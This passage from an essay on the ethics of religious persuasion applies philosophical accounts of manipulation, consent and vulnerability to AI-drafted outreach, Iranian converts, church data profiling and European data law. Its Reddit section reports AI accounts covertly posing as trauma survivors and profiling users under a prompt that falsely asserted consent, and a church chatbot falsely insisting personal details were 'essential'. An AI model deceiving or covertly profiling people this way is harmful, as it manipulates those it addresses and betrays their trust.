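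Klenk disagrees, using an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father tells his adult daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. His tactic can be obvious to her, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so the example is also a problem for Noggle's 1996 definition. Devout parents could say much the same to a son leaving their church, as could secular parents to a daughter who has started going to a mosque.

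Klenk has another objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Under that definition, if the newcomer sees through the false friendship in time, the church member hasn't manipulated him, even though the church member behaved the same way he would have if the newcomer hadn't noticed. The definition also covers some harmless behaviour. A sister who leaves a book about faith on her coffee table, hoping her brother will pick it up, is influencing him without his knowledge, but few people would think she had wronged him.

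Noggle has since tried to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. In his 2025 theory, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and giving in to pressure against one's better judgment is one kind of mistake. This covers a newcomer who joins the church because his friend threatens to drop him, even though he thinks he shouldn't join. But another newcomer facing the same threat might decide, after thinking it over, that the friendship is worth a baptism he doesn't believe in. He may have made no mistake, but the threat still looks manipulative.

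Pascal gives his advice to someone who wants to believe and tells him how the method works, which makes it less troubling than it first appears. Sunstein holds that a person's consent can justify manipulating him, and mentions a smoker who desperately wants to quit, whose position is similar to that of Pascal's man. It is less clear whether the advice is manipulative under Klenk's definition, since going to mass may produce belief without revealing any reason for it. Pascal might have replied that the man's passions were preventing him from believing, and that religious practice would quiet them.

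Using the same method on somebody who has not agreed to it is morally different. If the sister asks her brother to help with the coffee on Sundays and secretly hopes the habit will turn him into a believer, she has made Pascal's choice, to seek belief through practice, on his behalf.

None of these definitions handles every case well, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, none of which is necessary. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This approach suits an AI, which has to respond to the sister without waiting for an agreed definition.

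### Thiessen's criteria

Religious writers have instead asked what a good missionary may do. Thiessen says he writes as an advocate, not a neutral observer, but he still condemns deception, coercion and improper inducements. His most general criterion is dignity, which forbids treating a possible convert as an object or a pawn. From it he derives a criterion about coercion, which requires that people be free to choose for themselves. It covers psychological and social pressure as well as physical force. He also has criteria for truthfulness, humility, tolerance and motivation.

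He admits that many of these are vague. For example, the missionary and anthropologist Jacob Loewen worried that "friendship evangelism", in which church members befriend people to bring them to church, easily becomes a baited hook. But all friends use each other to some extent. Kant's principle forbids only treating a person *merely* as a means, and an observer can seldom tell whether someone is treating a friend that way.

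Psychological coercion is no easier to define. Critics of cults speak of "intense" or "prolonged" persuasion, and Thiessen asks how intense or prolonged it must be to count as coercion. Some describe coercion as an attack on a person's sense of self, but Thiessen points out that any serious conversion unsettles this to some degree, because the convert is re-examining beliefs he may have held for most of his life. Even violence does not always remove choice, since some people have refused to convert at swordpoint.

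Thiessen's partial solution is a continuum. Margaret Battin had already ranked methods of seeking converts by how aggressive they are. Her scale begins with missionaries who do good works and hope others will follow their example, continues through uninvited confrontation and material inducements, and ends with deception and exploitation. She considers more aggressive methods more objectionable. Thiessen complains that this makes all proselytizing at least slightly wrong by definition, so he wants the scale to start with persuasion that is not coercive at all.

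Thiessen places two examples at the acceptable end of the range. One is a Jehovah's Witness who stands quietly on a Denver street corner, holding out a magazine. The other is a Christian who argues for his religion to a Jewish colleague, fails to persuade her and remains her friend. At the far end is "flirty fishing", a practice of the Children of God in the 1970s. The group's leader, David Berg, sent women to start sexual relationships with men in order to convert them, and in 1979 he reported that they had won nearly 19,000 people. Thiessen recommends judging methods between these extremes case by case.

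He is right that persuasion belongs on the scale with no blame attached. But a single scale of coercion does not fit the false friend, who wrongs the newcomer through deception rather than force or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an approach like Sapir Handelman's, which measures pressure along one dimension and deception along another. The false friend ranks high for deception and low for pressure, while the father who dreads New York ranks the other way round, so an AI needs to look for both.

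### What an AI can check

An AI asked to write a religious message usually has only the request to go on. It can put these questions to the text:

1. Does the message contain a factual claim that the requester or the AI knows to be false?
2. Does it include a testimony that nobody gave?
3. Does it conceal why the writer is getting in touch?
4. Does it use a fear, shame or guilt that the requester knows the recipient has?
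5. Does it threaten the recipient with a loss, such as the end of a friendship, if he says no?

The AI can answer the question about false claims without judging doctrine. The sister can write that God answers prayer, because her brother will understand that as her belief, but not that scientists have proved that churchgoers never get depressed. An invented testimony is worse than an ordinary exaggeration, because readers give a testimony weight on the assumption that someone lived through it.

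A concealed purpose matters when the recipient would probably have declined if he had known about it, as when he accepts a dinner invitation and finds a pastor waiting for him. It matters less in cases like the book on the coffee table.

The question about fear needs the most judgment. A preacher who believes in hell has to mention something frightening to explain his message, and the fear he raises is at least about what he is claiming. A man's fear that his children are ashamed of him has no bearing on whether God exists. An AI should be much more willing to help someone describe a danger she believes in than to help her exploit an unrelated worry. The same caution applies to an atheist who wants to use his friend's fear of looking stupid, or to someone who pretends to be curious while asking a believer questions meant to weaken her faith.

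A request leaves out much of what the definitions depend on. The AI cannot tell whether the sister believes what she writes, whether her story is true, whether her brother has already asked her to stop, or whether she would cut him off if he said no. When it drafts a sermon, it does not know that a choir will be singing while the pastor reads it out.

An AI without religious beliefs is in the position of a speechwriter who drafts a sermon for a pastor without sharing his faith, rather than that of an unbelieving preacher. The congregation wants to know whether the pastor means what he says. The AI usually has to trust that the requester is sincere, but it no longer has reason to if he mentions that he thinks hell is nonsense and only wants the donations.

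The AI can also make dishonesty less likely. If the sister wants a personal story in her letter, the AI can ask her for one or leave a gap for her to fill. Inventing a moving story and trusting her to correct it would be careless in roughly Klenk's sense, because the AI would have chosen the story for its effect.

### Two letters to a brother

Suppose the sister tells the AI that her brother hasn't been to church since they were children, that she would love him to come with her at Easter, and that she doesn't want him to feel obliged. The AI can write that letter without hesitation. In it, she might tell him what the church has meant to her, describe the service and say that he is welcome to ignore the invitation. The letter can also be warm. If she misses singing next to him, she should say so, even though that may move him more than any argument would.

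Now suppose she instead tells the AI that her brother has thought of himself as a failure since his divorce and is terrified that his children will stop respecting him. She wants the letter to play on these feelings. She also wants it to claim falsely that Tom, their father's old friend, asks about her brother every Sunday, and to invite her brother to dinner without mentioning that the pastor is coming.

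This letter would contain a false claim, a concealed purpose and an appeal to a fear chosen because it hurts. Sunstein's remark about betrayal suggests testing a request by imagining that the brother later reads what his sister typed. He might roll his eyes at the plain request, but this one would show him that she had listed his weak points and asked a machine to use them. The test isn't perfect, since some people resent any attempt to convert them, but here he would have good reason to feel betrayed.

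Her aim is still legitimate, so the AI should not simply refuse. It can offer her an honest letter and tell her what it left out and why. The letter can acknowledge the divorce, though whether she should wait until he is through the worst of it is a separate question. "I know this year has been hard, and people there were good to me when I was struggling" is fair to write if it is true. It offers him something that might help and leaves him free to decline. "Your kids need a father they can look up to" uses the same facts to shame him.

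Some sentences fall in between. "The kids would love to see you there" could be kind news or a way of using his fear about them, depending on whether the kids said so. The AI doesn't know whether they did, so it should ask her.

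## Approaching people in distress, dependence or danger

If the brother's divorce has left him unable to think clearly, his sister should probably wait before she invites him to church. Grief, dementia, psychosis and childhood can all limit a person's judgment and lead them to agree to something they would otherwise turn down.

Other people have sound judgment but depend on the person trying to persuade them. A patient may worry that refusing to pray with a nurse will affect her care. A prisoner, a refugee or an employee can have the same worry about whoever controls his parole report, food or wages.

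Conversion itself can also be dangerous. A convert may face prosecution, violence from relatives or a custody fight, even if he is thinking clearly and owes the persuader nothing. Deconversion can bring the same dangers, and the wife in the second request might face some of them if her husband persuaded her.

It helps to distinguish weakened judgment, dependence and danger because they need different remedies. Waiting helps a mourner, but it does little for a patient who will still depend on the same nurse next week. The patient would be better off if somebody else handled religious conversations. That would do nothing for a convert whose uncle has threatened to kill him. A refugee may have all three problems if she has just lost a child, sleeps in a mission's shelter and comes from a country that jails converts.

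### The case for leaving them alone

The simplest policy would be to keep religion away from people in distress, dependence or danger unless they already practise it. A person who converts in despair may regret it later, and even a well-meaning missionary can't easily tell conviction from gratitude or fear. A less scrupulous missionary has a reason to seek out people who find it hard to say no.

But many people want religion most when they are distressed. The Iranian convert Rostampour (2022) recalls that as a Muslim teenager he was so afraid of his parents dying that he went into their bedroom at night to check that they were breathing. When he was 17, a relative who had recently become a Christian visited the family and told them about Jesus. He was young and frightened, and by his account the visit was her idea, so almost any protective rule would have kept her away. He is glad she came.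 People who regret converting out of fear are less likely to tell their story in a Christian magazine, so his account is weak evidence of how often such approaches turn out well. It does show that a blanket refusal to help with them would prevent some that people are later glad of.

The same is true of people fleeing their country. Faulkner's *US ministry is sharing the Gospel with Iranians fleeing to Armenia* describes a pastor who meets Iranians at the border crossing on the Arax River. They may be exhausted and need help, which gives him an advantage over them. They have also just left a country where proselytizing is illegal, and some may be able to ask about Christianity safely for the first time.

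### What religious codes say

The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), the Catholic Church's declaration on religious freedom, defends the right of religious communities to teach their faith in public. The same paragraph tells them to avoid any hint of coercion and any "dishonorable or unworthy" persuasion, "especially when dealing with poor or uneducated people". It calls such conduct an abuse of one's own right and a violation of other people's.

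Poverty and lack of schooling are different problems, though. A poor person may depend on the missionary for food and still be able to judge a sermon very well. Assuming that people with little education can't weigh a religious claim would repeat the mistake of Galley's professor, who said nothing to the waitress. The sentence makes more sense as a warning against exploiting an advantage than as advice to avoid such people.

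The Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue's *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011) is a more detailed code, which the Vatican body wrote over five years with the World Council of Churches and the World Evangelical Alliance. The three bodies said that together they represented 90% of the world's Christians (Religion Clause, 2011). They were responding to allegations that Christians used incentives to convert the poor and vulnerable. Christian Today's *Setting a biblical standard in Christian witness* calls these allegations "usually false". The code says that exploiting poverty and need "has no place in Christian outreach", and it tells Christians not to offer "allurements", including money. It also warns against exploiting people's need for healing, and asks that converts have enough time to reflect and prepare. These are recommendations, and the three bodies can't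 enforce them on an independent mission.

Judaism and Islam have much older texts on the subject. The Talmud tells rabbis to ask a would-be convert whether he knows that Jews are persecuted and oppressed, and to accept him if he knows and still wants to join. The Quran's list of people who may receive *zakat*, the alms that Muslims owe, includes "those whose hearts are to be reconciled". Many classical jurists took this to include non-Muslims whom a gift might draw toward Islam, while others thought the category had lapsed. The first interpretation allows Muslims to use gifts to attract converts, which the 2011 code forbids Christians to do, although Christians have also offered food for conversions.

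### Rules short of silence

One compromise is to answer religious questions but never raise the subject. This leaves the timing to the vulnerable person, and it suits an AI because chatbots usually just respond to messages. But the answer has to stay close to the question. If a widower asks a church's chatbot what time the funeral mass starts, it shouldn't go on to tell him how to be saved. The rule is too strict if it forbids people to mention that help exists. A hospital notice saying that a chaplain is available lets a patient who would never have thought of asking decide whether to call.

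A second rule forbids making aid conditional on accepting a creed. It comes from the Red Cross Code of Conduct, which many aid agencies have signed. The rule leaves open what an agency may say while it helps. World Vision (2019), a Christian aid organisation, has promised both to bear witness to Jesus and not to proselytise, and concedes that this raises "a storm of questions".

Radical's *Ministry in Iran Continues, Despite Persecution* describes a house church that fed hungry families after the war of June 2025. Sam Ahmadi, a Radical ministry partner who spoke with the church's pastor, concluded that a bowl of soup "can become a bridge to someone's soul". Nothing in the story suggests that the families had to listen to anything in return. A hungry man might still suspect that his next bowl depends on how he responds to the church's message, so the church should tell him that it doesn't,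 and feed him however he responds. If a charity asks an AI to write a leaflet for food parcels, the AI can add, without being asked, that the food doesn't depend on how people respond. It should not write a leaflet that promises parcels to people who attend a service.

People also suggest involving a guardian or chaplain. A good chaplain is used to helping patients of several religions and none, and is accountable to the hospital. A guardian is riskier because he may want the conversion himself. Suppose a son asks an AI for simple phrases that would lead his mother, who has dementia and was an atheist all her life, to accept Jesus. The fairest guide is what she valued when she was well, so the AI should decline. For the same reason, it should decline to help an atheist son talk his devout mother out of saying the rosary, but it could help her say it.

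*Dignitatis Humanae* says that parents have the right to decide their children's religious education, and that forcing children to attend lessons that contradict their parents' beliefs violates that right. An AI should not help a youth worker convert a ten-year-old without her parents' knowledge. Involving parents is much riskier when they might hurt the child. A 17-year-old whose family would beat him for asking an AI about Christianity needs answers and perhaps a child protection service.

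The remaining rule is to allow time before any commitment. Believers can object that a dying patient has no time, which is a good objection if the patient is asking for baptism. The rule matters most for steps that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as giving away savings, leaving a spouse or telling a hostile family about a conversion. It matters much less for a prayer that someone can later regret without losing anything. Waiting also can't restore the judgment of a person with advanced dementia.

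### Kairos and the danger to converts in Iran

Kairos, the outreach chatbot for Iran and other countries, shows how hard it is to protect people from danger at a distance. Transform Iran (2025), the mission that runs it, says it built the chatbot on the Bible and nearly 7,000 articles from its centre for apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. Staff condensed and supplemented this material to produce 5,286 entries. Kairos answers only questions about faith and doctrine. If it has no answer, it tells the user and flags the question for staff, who promise a reply within 48 hours. The mission made Kairos for the church in Iran but has since opened it to all seekers (Christianity Daily, June 2026).

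Iranian prosecutors don't usually charge people with conversion itself. Christianity Today reports that a prosecutor cleared Esmaeil Narimanpour and seven other converts in 2021 because changing religion was not a crime under Iranian law. The next year the authorities ordered Narimanpour to attend ten sessions with Muslim clerics, and they later arrested him again on Christmas Eve. Most charges now fall under Article 500 bis of the penal code, which punishes "propaganda contrary to the holy religion of Islam". People who had financial or organisational help from abroad face up to ten years in prison. It is unclear whether a court would count a foreign chatbot as such help, but a user has reason to worry.

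Middle East Concern's *Scapegoats* (2026), a joint report by four Christian organisations, counts 254 arrests of Christians in Iran in 2025, up from 139 the year before. The army dismissed an officer with 23 years of service for converting. Courts sent at least five converts to "cult treatment clinics" to return them to Islam, an attempt to convert people who are in no position to refuse. Article18's *‘Scapegoating’ of Christians the focus of 2026 annual report* (2026) reports that courts sentenced 73 Christians, down from 96 in 2024, but to more years in total. Iran's government says it punishes security offences. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, responds in Christianity Daily's *Iran Brands Christian Converts Security Threats Amid Church Seizure, UN Rapporteur Says* that these charges are sometimes for house-church gatherings or the "dissemination of information".

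Sources disagree about how much danger ordinary converts face in Iran. Landinfo's *Forhold for kristne konvertitter* (2025), by the Norwegian immigration authorities' independent research unit, concludes that Iran mainly convicts house-church leaders and people who evangelise. A Christian leader who had been imprisoned in Iran told Landinfo that officers question ordinary members and make them sign a promise to stay away. Article18, however, told Landinfo in a March 2025 e-mail that only 11 of the 96 people convicted in 2024 were pastors, evangelists or organisers. Landinfo asked for evidence and received none. It also found that the organisations behind the arrest figures define arrests differently. But its report covers 2022 to 2024, and Iranian authorities arrested more than 50 Christians in the month after the 2025 war.

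Even so, it seems fairly clear that spreading Christianity in Iran is more dangerous than believing in it quietly. In September 2026 a Texas ministry said that, by its own count, Iran had killed 33 of its ministers, according to Christianity Daily's *Iran Kills 33 Christian Ministers, Detains More Than 130 as Persecution Intensifies*. Transform Iran wants its converts to evangelise in turn, and its chief executive, Lana Silk, talks of users "waiting to bring that message to your loved ones". A user who does so joins the people the authorities most want to stop, and a responsible chatbot would tell him so beforehand.

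The main safeguard Transform Iran offers is anonymity. Silk told Seale that people who contact a person expose themselves because the government may notice, whereas with Kairos "no one needs to know who you are". The mission also provides a free VPN, which encrypts a user's connection and hides which sites he visits, but not necessarily the fact that he is using a VPN. TechRadar's *Iranians threatened with legal action for using VPNs to bypass internet blocks* reported that during the 2026 internet blackout, the authorities warned that connecting through one would "be treated as a crime". ASL19's *Connection at a cost* (2026) found no definitive evidence that the authorities could identify VPN users, but considered it plausible, especially when more than 98% of users were offline and there was little other traffic to hide in.

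A VPN can't protect the phone itself either. Christian Today's *Iran's Christians experiencing '1984-style nightmare'* describes spyware that copies screenshots of conversations, and in one 2025 case a judge handed two converts' phones to the intelligence ministry. Kairos's promise of an answer within 48 hours means that the user has to connect a second time and that staff read some of the questions. His anonymity therefore depends partly on how staff store the questions, which Transform Iran does not explain in its announcement. If Kairos really keeps to faith and doctrine, it may not help someone who asks whether to delete the conversation.

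AI probably protects the people who send the message better than those who receive it. According to Mission Network News' *Heart4Iran introduces Mohabat GPT*, another ministry, Heart4Iran, sees AI-generated presenters as a way to avoid using real ones, whose families in Iran could get into trouble. This doesn't remove the risk to a viewer in Iran, who still has the video on his phone.

An AI should still answer an Iranian who asks about Jesus. He knows the country he lives in, and refusing him would help enforce the state's censorship. The Talmud's approach suits his case, so the AI should tell him about the danger and then respect his decision. But if a man in Los Angeles wants help writing to his cousin in Isfahan with a page of Bible verses, he risks nothing himself, while the cousin would have the verses on his phone without having agreed to it. The AI should point this out before drafting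 anything and suggest waiting until the two can talk in person. It should give the same advice to an exile who wants to send his cousin arguments for atheism.

Converts can also suffer where the law protects them. Guidance for British and Irish churches warns that conversion can hurt loved ones and lead to ostracism, as Church Times' *Beware pitfalls when witnessing to other faiths, Churches Together warns* (2017) reported.

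### Messages to mourners

The volunteer in the third request wants messages for recently bereaved people. Leaving aside how he got the list, suppose his church runs a bereavement group on Thursday evenings. The message offers condolences, says that the church runs the group and that people of any belief can come, and mentions that the evening ends with an optional prayer. It gives a phone number and promises that nobody will press them for a reply. An AI can write this, and the church can send it in the week of the funeral, when some people badly want company. If there is also a talk about life after death, the message should mention it.

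Now suppose the volunteer wants a campaign of messages. A widow would receive condolences the day after the funeral, and two days later a message asking whether she knows where she will go when she dies. A third message would urge her to give her life to Christ that Sunday. The volunteer explains that people are "open" in the first week.

He has chosen the week in which she is least able to weigh an answer, and he wants her decision before it ends. The checks for false claims and unrelated fears would not catch this problem, because each message might be sincere and a question about death is relevant to a widow. He might reply that grief makes people face a question they have avoided for years, but if so, she will still care about it in the spring. If he says that she might die before then, the same argument would justify pressing everyone every day.

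The AI should decline to write the second and third messages and offer to improve the first. It should give the same answer to an atheist group that wants to ask parents where God was, in the same week that their prayers for a sick child failed. If the widow later rings the church and asks whether her husband is at peace, the volunteer can tell her what he believes.

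## Personal data, targeting and consent

Whether the volunteer should write to mourners at all depends partly on how he got their names. His church may have held the funerals, in which case the families gave it their telephone numbers. He may have copied the names from death notices, or bought them from a company that uses people's online searches to guess who is grieving. A widow would probably welcome a kind message from the church that buried her husband, but be appalled by the same message if she learned that a stranger had paid for her name.

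A recipient can consent to four different things:

1. contact from the requester
2. the collection and storage of information about her
3. a message fitted to that information
4. a change in what she believes and how she lives

Agreeing to one of these doesn't mean agreeing to the others. The widow gave the church her number so that someone could ring about the hymns. She did not agree to let the church record that she cried on the phone, or to let an AI use that record to write the next message to her.

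Honoring a refusal can require keeping some personal data. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland keep a list of people who have asked them not to call. They told the country's data protection ombudsman that congregations could not respect this wish without recording a name and address, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jehovah's Witnesses v. Finland* (2023). They were right, and an outreach chatbot that stored no data might likewise keep contacting someone who had asked it to stop.

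Asking a stranger for permission to make contact is already making contact, so a fair rule lets people make one polite approach and requires them to stop if the answer is no. But someone who wants to keep notes on another person, or have an AI tailor messages to them, can nearly always ask first.

### Agreeing to become someone else

Consent to conversion itself raises a harder problem, because people may not be able to know beforehand what they are consenting to. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences and goals. Her standard example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also imagines Dracula inviting you to become a vampire. You can learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what it will be like to be one. The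 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* cites Helen De Cruz and Chan as arguing that religious conversion is transformative too.

If Paul is right, the brother can read about his sister's church and sit through its services without learning what it is like to pray and feel sure that someone is listening. Neither his sister's testimony nor anyone else's can tell him what it would be like for him. Likewise, the wife in the second request can't know what living without God would be like for her, and if her husband has never had a faith to lose, he can't know either.

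Several philosophers reply that people can know a good deal in advance. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood. By the same reasoning, a lapsed Catholic can probably imagine becoming an Anglican better than a lifelong atheist can imagine becoming a Muslim. Nate Sharadin notes that new parents can expect to be short of sleep and money, whatever parenthood feels like. A possible convert can likewise find out how often he would have to pray, what he could no longer eat and which relatives might stop speaking to him.

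Statistics about a group help less than they seem to in predicting one person's experience. Sarah Moss argues that even if half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, a particular woman can't conclude that she has a one in two chance of finding it so unless she can rule out belonging to a group with different odds. A church's report of how happy its members are has the same problem, because those members chose to join and stay, and the brother may not resemble them.

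These replies don't show that anyone can fully foresee a conversion, but consent can't require that, or nobody could consent to marriage or parenthood. Consent can require that the recipient get the facts available beforehand. If a group tells members to cut off anyone who leaves, a newcomer needs to know this before he joins, and an AI that drafts the group's membership invitation should include it.

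Paul's account also weakens the common excuse that the person will be grateful later. The husband may say that his wife will thank him once she is free of her religion, and a missionary may say the same about a convert. Even if both are right, later gratitude does not show that the wife or the convert would have agreed beforehand, because the change alters the values they use to judge it.

A person can still consent to one step at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love in this way. Smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner with them isn't transformative, but decades later the couple share a life they could not have imagined at the start. The brother can agree to read a letter, then to come at Easter, and much later to be baptized, provided that he knows what each step is and can stop. He is in a weaker position if somebody has planned all the steps from a file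 about him that he has never seen.

### Looking for people in crisis

Gloo, the technology company that bought a church chatbot in 2025, had already spent years helping churches find people to approach. A 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*, reported that more than 30,000 churches had signed up. In its marketing documents, Gloo described profiles of about 245 million people in the United States and said it could predict who might have a troubled marriage, depression, anxiety or a propensity for addiction.

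According to the documents, Gloo made one of these predictions by acquiring a list of 30,000 divorced couples and looking for what they had in common, such as heavy credit-card use and recent travel bookings. It then searched for married people who behaved similarly and found more than 33 million, roughly a quarter of all married Americans, so most of them were probably in no particular danger of divorce. A report for a church near Kansas City predicted that 26% of people nearby were likely to experience opioid addiction, but that only 3% of households included someone depressed or anxious. These figures are hard to believe, since depression and anxiety are far more common than opioid addiction.

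Gloo replied that giving churches the same technology as large corporations was "the right thing to do", and that it followed state privacy laws. It said churches never saw names or exact locations in the data it bought from others. It would not say where its mental-health and addiction data came from, but after the newspaper began asking questions, it said it had stopped using that data. Its main supplier of consumer data, Wunderman Thompson, ended their contract and asked Gloo to delete the data. Wunderman gave no reason, but Gloo said it was because the partnership had become public.

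The company also ran search advertisements, which were less troubling. Someone who searched for "how to deal with grief" might see one that led to a page where they could leave their contact details for a local church. One woman whose son had died did so, and a worker for a Dallas church phoned her, prayed with her and told her how to sign up for the church and for a counselling charity. She had agreed to the call if the page made clear who would phone, whereas a wife whose spending resembled that of divorced couples had not agreed to anything.

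Churches can answer that people in crisis need help and that somebody has to find them, but finding them may not require profiles. Sam Neves, an official at the Seventh-day Adventist Church's headquarters, told the Journal that general advertisements had brought more responses than ones aimed at specific groups. This is one church's experience, but it is more credible because the church had good reason to want targeting to work.

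Gloo now also sells chatbots to ministries, a practice that *Should Christians Harness AI Chatbots As a Force For Good?* (Smith, 2025) criticises from a Christian point of view. If a company combined a chatbot with crisis predictions, the chatbot could start a conversation with a woman whose marriage the company had predicted was failing. She would have no way of knowing why it kept bringing up her marriage.

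### Notes on the neighbours

Bless Every Home, an American app, gives churches information about individual households. *Community Connector*, an older sales page for the app, offered churches 18 "likely attributes" for each home, including ethnicity, language and marital status, as well as targeted mailing lists to download. The New Republic's *How Evangelicals Use Digital Surveillance to Target the Unconverted* reports that users could also filter neighbourhoods by religion, Hispanic country of origin, "assimilation" and whether children lived in a home.

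The New Republic is openly hostile to the project, but much of its evidence comes from a training video by one of the app's customers. In the video, Kevin Greeson of the missionary network Global Gates suggests adding notes on households, such as "Mother is in the hospital". When a trainee asks how to answer people who have concerns about the app, Greeson concedes that "it's an invasion of privacy", though he also says all the information is public. The magazine disputes this because much of the information comes from commercial data firms.

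Greeson told the magazine that Global Gates was only a customer, that its missionaries kept the data confidential, and that only one or two people in a partner church could see it. He said Global Gates used the lists of homes with children only for invitations to holiday Bible schools. The app's makers did not respond, but the Bless App's *About us* page describes the original product as a way for Christians "to better know and love their neighbors", and says that a new owner acquired it in 2024 and renamed it.

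Some people who use the app no doubt love their neighbours. But a refugee who opens the door to a stranger may not realise that the stranger already has a guess at her religion and origin. Despite the church's good intentions, a leaked list could also help someone who wanted to harm Muslims find their homes.

A chatbot can get personal details simply by asking for them, and it may keep asking after someone refuses. When Adam Fenton asked Apostle Stephen, a church assistant, about congregations in Coventry, it first asked for his name, email address and phone number. He said he would rather not share them, and it replied that they were "essential". He asked it to give him the church details first, and it refused again. After a prayer for salvation, it asked for his details a fourth time.

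An assistant can give out a church's address without knowing who is asking, so the claim that it needed his details was false. Fenton wonders in Open Forum whether the exchange was unrepresentative, and the article includes no response from the church. A single conversation can't show how such assistants usually behave. Still, this problem is easy to fix. A chatbot should give the address to anyone who asks and mention once that visitors may leave a number if they want a call.

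### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members invite others to change their minds by stating an opinion and asking for arguments against it, and they award a "delta" to replies that shift their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes their method.

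The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the AI saw only the post. For a personalized reply, another AI first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, but not religion. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. In every case the system wrote 16 candidates, an AI judge picked the best, and an account posted it after a delay.

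The researchers dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478. Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. Some of the AI accounts used invented life stories, which weakens the comparison with humans. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human users can lie too, but most probably don't invent a new identity to suit the argument. A delta also doesn't show that someone still held the new view a week later.

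The researchers profiled people without asking them, but the personalized replies did only about one percentage point better than the generic ones, which is well within the margin of error. In much larger experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and Tappin also found that personalization added less than special training or prompting did.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. In *META*, CMV Mod Team (2025) objected that the AI had targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for", and said they would have refused permission. The moderators also cited a comment accusing members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The researchers answered that the forum's users ask for opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment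 for harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quoted Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, calling the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

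The draft had already circulated, though, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% and referred to other people's identities in 46%. The second figure is weak evidence of profiling, since a comment that merely mentioned teenagers could count.

The researchers' defence is half right. Unlike the brother and the wife, the users had consented to an attempt to change their minds. But they had not agreed to let an AI work out their race from their old posts, and the forum's ban on undisclosed AI gave them reason to think they were arguing with people.

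404 Media also published the instructions for the profiling AI, which included the false claim that the users "have provided informed consent" and told it not to worry about privacy. An AI given a stranger's posts and a claim like that has only the requester's word that the stranger consented. It should at least ask what the stranger agreed to, and it should not guess the stranger's religion for someone who hopes to change it.

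### Religious belief in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats religious and philosophical beliefs as a special category of personal data, along with health, ethnic origin and political opinions. Article 9 forbids organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Because the category includes philosophical beliefs, the rule also protects an atheist on a church's list. Another exception lets religious and philosophical associations keep such data on their members, former members and regular contacts, with safeguards, but it doesn't cover strangers.

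A second law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if users consent. A mission in Lyon can't have a social network show its advertisement to users the network has profiled as Muslims, though it can advertise to everyone in the city. Neither law treats grief as special-category data. A record that a man has depression is health data, but a record that his wife died last week is ordinary personal data, even though it may be more useful to someone who wants to convert him.

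European courts have also ruled on notes kept by individual believers. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland sometimes wrote down the names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances of people they had met at the door, without telling them, to prepare for later visits. In 2013 Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the community from collecting such data without consent. The community answered that the notes were private, and that Witnesses used them to remember which questions they had promised to answer or to avoid visiting someone too often.

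The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-25/17 Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) rejected this argument. EU data law exempts purely personal or household activity, but the judges held that preaching from door to door extends beyond the preacher's private life. Handwritten notes fall under the law if their structure makes it easy to look up a particular person later. The community shares responsibility for the notes because it organises and encourages the preaching, even if it never sees them. The court was interpreting an older directive, but Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 10 July 2018, C-25/17, Jehovah's Witnesses* treats the ruling as a benchmark for the GDPR too.

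The community then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, that Finland had violated its freedom of religion. The court ruled against the community in 2023. Courthouse News reported that the judges could not see why having to ask people for permission would damage the core of that freedom. The Witnesses had given no evidence that the rule discouraged preaching.

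This seems right, though the notes could benefit the people in them. The case began with a complaint that alleged, among other things, that Witnesses who knew sign language were visiting deaf people. A deaf man who wants to talk about the Bible is better off with a visitor who can sign. But if someone asks his permission to note that he is deaf, he can tell them he would like a visitor who signs.

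### Where knowing a friend ends

The Witnesses had also asked why the law should regulate their notes but not conversations with friends and family. One possible answer is that the sister writing to her brother knows about his divorce because he told her or because she was there. He knows just as much about her, and he can tell her if the letter annoys him. When she mentions to an AI that he used to love a certain hymn, she is using the kind of knowledge siblings ordinarily use when they write to each other. EU law generally doesn't regulate her use of it either, although the company that runs the AI still has duties regarding what she types.

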